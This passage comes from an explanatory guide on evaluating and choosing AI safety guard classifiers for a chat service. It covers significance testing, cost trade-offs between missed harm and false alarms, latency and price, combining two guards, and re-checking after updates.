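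Teams that have a fixed limit on false alarms instead of a cost ratio can set every guard to that limit and compare recall. The result may differ sharply from the F1 ranking. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared LeanGuard, a small guard that Na trained, with the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-1B. Their average F1 scores were close, at 82.9 and 82.1, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to GuardReasoner's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room for a strict threshold. A different way of extracting its scores might narrow the gap.

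### Comparing the guards on the other half

With their new thresholds, A and B are closer than in the benchmark example. On the 200 harmful messages in the second half, A catches 180 and B catches 170.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| A misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Both guards read the same messages, so the 162 that both catch and the 12 that both miss reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the 26 on which they differ:

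χ² = (18 − 8)² / (18 + 8) = 3.85

The 5% limit is 3.84, so A's lead is barely significant. The exact version of the test treats each of the 26 messages as a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would then occur about 8% of the time, so A's lead isn't significant on the exact test.

The two versions differ because χ² replaces the coin tosses with a smooth curve, while the exact test tends to be too cautious in small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, also describes this test as usually preferred for small and moderate samples. Here the mid-p test gives p = 0.052, so A probably catches more, but 200 harmful messages are too few to be sure.

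With this much disagreement, the team would need about 400 harmful messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and about 2,500 for a difference of 2 points. Testing each guard on different messages would be wasteful, because detecting the 5-point difference would then take about 680 harmful messages per guard.

When comparing two guards, the number of texts they disagree on matters as much as the gap in recall. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, PolyGuard-Qwen and the small general model Ministral 3B both caught 92.9% of the harmful prompts, 2 percentage points below Qwen3Guard, but only PolyGuard-Qwen's gap was statistically significant. A lead of 22 texts is convincing if two guards disagree on 30 texts, but not if they disagree on 200.

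Comparing more guards requires a stricter significance threshold. Five guards make ten pairs, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by ten. A's lead over B wouldn't come close to being significant at 0.5%.

### From error rates to a decision

Catching more harm doesn't make A the better choice, because the team also has to count false alarms. On the 1,000 harmless messages, A flags 40 and B flags 25. For a day's traffic of 200,000 messages, that means:

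| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | 200 | 300 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 7,920 | 4,950 |
| Daily cost, in false alarms | 11,920 | 10,950 |

Guard A stops 100 more harmful messages a day than guard B, but it also wrongly flags 2,970 more harmless ones. A is therefore the better choice only if missing a harmful message is more than about 30 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. The team considers it 20 times as bad, so B is the better choice for this service.

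If the team had not corrected for the extra harmful messages in the sample, it would have chosen A. The uncorrected weighted errors total 20 × 20 + 40 = 440 for A and 30 × 20 + 25 = 625 for B. The correction is needed because one message in six is harmful in the sample, but only one in a hundred is harmful in the traffic.

B's advantage of 970 false alarms a day is uncertain. Suppose 15 of the harmless messages set off both guards, 25 set off only A, and 10 set off only B. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 2,100 false alarms a day in A's favour to 4,000 in B's.

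If the team wants a clearer answer, it should label messages on which A and B disagree, because the choice of guard makes no difference to a message that both flag or both let through. At these rates the guards disagree on about 3.6% of traffic, so 1,000 labelled disagreements are as informative for this choice as 28,000 labelled random messages. They would narrow the interval to roughly 1,750 false alarms a day either side of the estimate. A gap of 970 would still be hard to distinguish from zero, so the team could then reasonably treat the guards as equal and take the faster one.

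### Three rival ways to rank guards

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* ranks guards by recall, which ignores false alarms. On that benchmark, Qwen3Guard catches 6.7 percentage points more of the harmful texts than NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, but it also flags about 15 points more of the harmless ones. Since 55% of the benchmark's texts are harmful, Qwen3Guard is the better choice there if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. On a service where 1% of texts are harmful, a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad.

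Young recommends ranking guards by how well they hold up on prompts from outside public benchmarks. This is good advice for choosing test texts, and unpublished messages from the app's own users satisfy it. Young's experiment is less convincing as a reason to prefer the guards that held up best in it, because Young estimates a margin of error of 8.2 points for accuracy on the 145 new prompts. Ordinary traffic also contains few determined attacks, so the app's team should keep a separate set of newly written attacks and report recall on that set separately.

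Artificial Analysis advises leaning towards whichever error does less harm to the product. This comes closest to the expected-cost rule, but it leaves out prevalence. A clinical service that leans towards recall may still find that a restrictive guard's false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents if only one message in 5,000 is harmful. The cost formula takes more work to apply than any of the three rules, but it shows when each of them would give the wrong answer.

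### Latency and price

Artificial Analysis measured latency by sending each guard 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests. This makes guards comparable but doesn't show how fast they respond when hundreds of users write at once. The app's team should measure latency under its own peak load and look at the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average.

An input guard can run while the main model is starting its answer. If the guard finishes first, users notice no delay, but the company still pays for the answers it discards. An output guard's delay is harder to hide because the guard has to hold back text or check it as it streams. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, avoids a second large model by reading the main model's internal activity as it generates text, which adds 0.8–2.3% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model. Only companies that run the main model themselves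 can use this method.

Price depends heavily on how the operator runs the guard. Waibl and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B costs $0.129 per 1,000 prompts when it handles them one at a time and $0.004 in batches. For the app, that comes to about $26 a day one at a time or 80 cents a day in batches.

*CircleGuardBench*, a leaderboard from the guard vendor White Circle, combines accuracy and speed in one score. A guard with perfect accuracy scores at most 0.7 if it exceeds the time limit. This scoring method suits few real services. If an app can tolerate a delay of 200 milliseconds, a guard that takes 20 milliseconds is no more useful than an equally accurate one that takes 150, and a guard that takes 900 is unusable however accurate it is.

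### Using two guards

The company could also run both guards and block a message if either flags it, or only if both do. The second half of the sample already contains the results.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Cost per message, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| B alone | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Either flags | 0.94 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Both flag | 0.81 | 0.015 | 0.053 |

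If the guards' misses were unrelated, the "either" rule would catch 98.5% of harmful messages. It catches only 94% because both guards tend to miss the same messages. Two guards from one family, or with similar training data, would probably share even more misses.

The "both" rule is slightly cheaper than B alone and adds little computation, because B checks every message and A checks only the 3.3% that B flags. *PGuard* describes the same arrangement, with a slower guard reviewing what the built-in one flags. The second guard can cancel the first one's false alarms, but it can't catch what the first one misses because those messages never reach it.

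Another design sends the messages that the first guard classifies with low confidence to a larger guard. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) paired its small guard with YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B. On PolyGuard's multilingual prompts, the small guard alone had an F1 of 66.2 and the large one 85.8. Sending 43% of prompts to the large guard gave an F1 of 77.4, and sending 62% gave 81.1.

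Whether this saves time depends on the large guard. The small one takes 0.020 seconds per request and the large one 0.051, so if 43% of requests are passed on, the average is 0.020 + 0.43 × 0.051 = 0.042 seconds. If 62% are passed on, the average is 0.052 seconds, which is no faster than the large guard alone, and F1 is 4.7 points worse. The pair is more useful with a slow second guard such as WildGuard, which took 0.744 seconds in the same test, or under heavy load, where the small guard can process many requests at once.

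### Teams without labelled data

A company that hasn't launched yet has no traffic to label, but it can write test messages from its policy, as Kang and colleagues did from published rules. Each pair of messages has one that breaks a rule and a nearly identical one that doesn't. A few hundred pairs will show which guards fail to apply the company's rules, though not how often real users will set off a false alarm.

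If a language model writes the test messages, it shouldn't be related to any guard on the shortlist. In an early version of their benchmark, Waibl and colleagues generated some of the texts with a Mistral model, and Ministral 3B came out far ahead with a recall of about 97%. After they had an unrelated model paraphrase those texts, its recall dropped to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

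A company with traffic but no labels can still run two guards on it and have someone read a hundred of the messages they disagree on. How often a guard flags isn't a reliable guide to the share of messages that are harmful, because a small change in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If a guard with a recall of 0.90 flags 4.9% of messages, a false-positive rate of 4% implies that about 1% of messages are harmful, but 3% implies about 2%.

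For cases where privacy rules forbid anyone to read the messages, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, used a second model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. They drew on public labelled datasets and tested the predictions on a dataset they had held back, repeating this for 13 datasets. With GPT-5.4 as the second model, 84% of the predictions about an IBM guard were correct, although the guard was right only 58% of the time. Predicting whether a yes-or-no verdict is right amounts to giving your own verdict, so GPT-5.4 would have been the better guard, though slower and more expensive.

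Cheaper models that gave a probability were useful for ranking verdicts from most to least doubtful. A team could use that ranking to decide which messages go to a stronger automated guard. The probabilities were off by 20 points or more on average, so Faulkner and colleagues advise against using them to estimate a guard's overall accuracy.

### Checking again after an update

The choice holds only for one version of the guard, with one threshold, prompt format and policy, on one kind of traffic. The team should record all of these along with the software that runs the guard, since changing that software alone can change the guard's verdicts.

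When the maker releases a new version, the team should first set the threshold again, because a score of 0.3 may not mean the same in the new version. It can then run the old and new versions on the same labelled messages and apply McNemar's test to harmful and harmless messages separately. After several rounds, the team will have started to favour versions that happen to suit those messages, so it needs to add fresh ones.

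Traffic can also change while the guard stays the same. The share of messages that the guard flags is easy to track, and a sudden jump is a reason to look closer. A steady share is weak evidence that the guard still works, because at 1% prevalence most flags are false alarms. If guard B started missing half the harmful messages, the share it flags would fall only from 3.3% to 3.0%. Detecting the problem would require regularly labelling new messages, including some that the guard let through.
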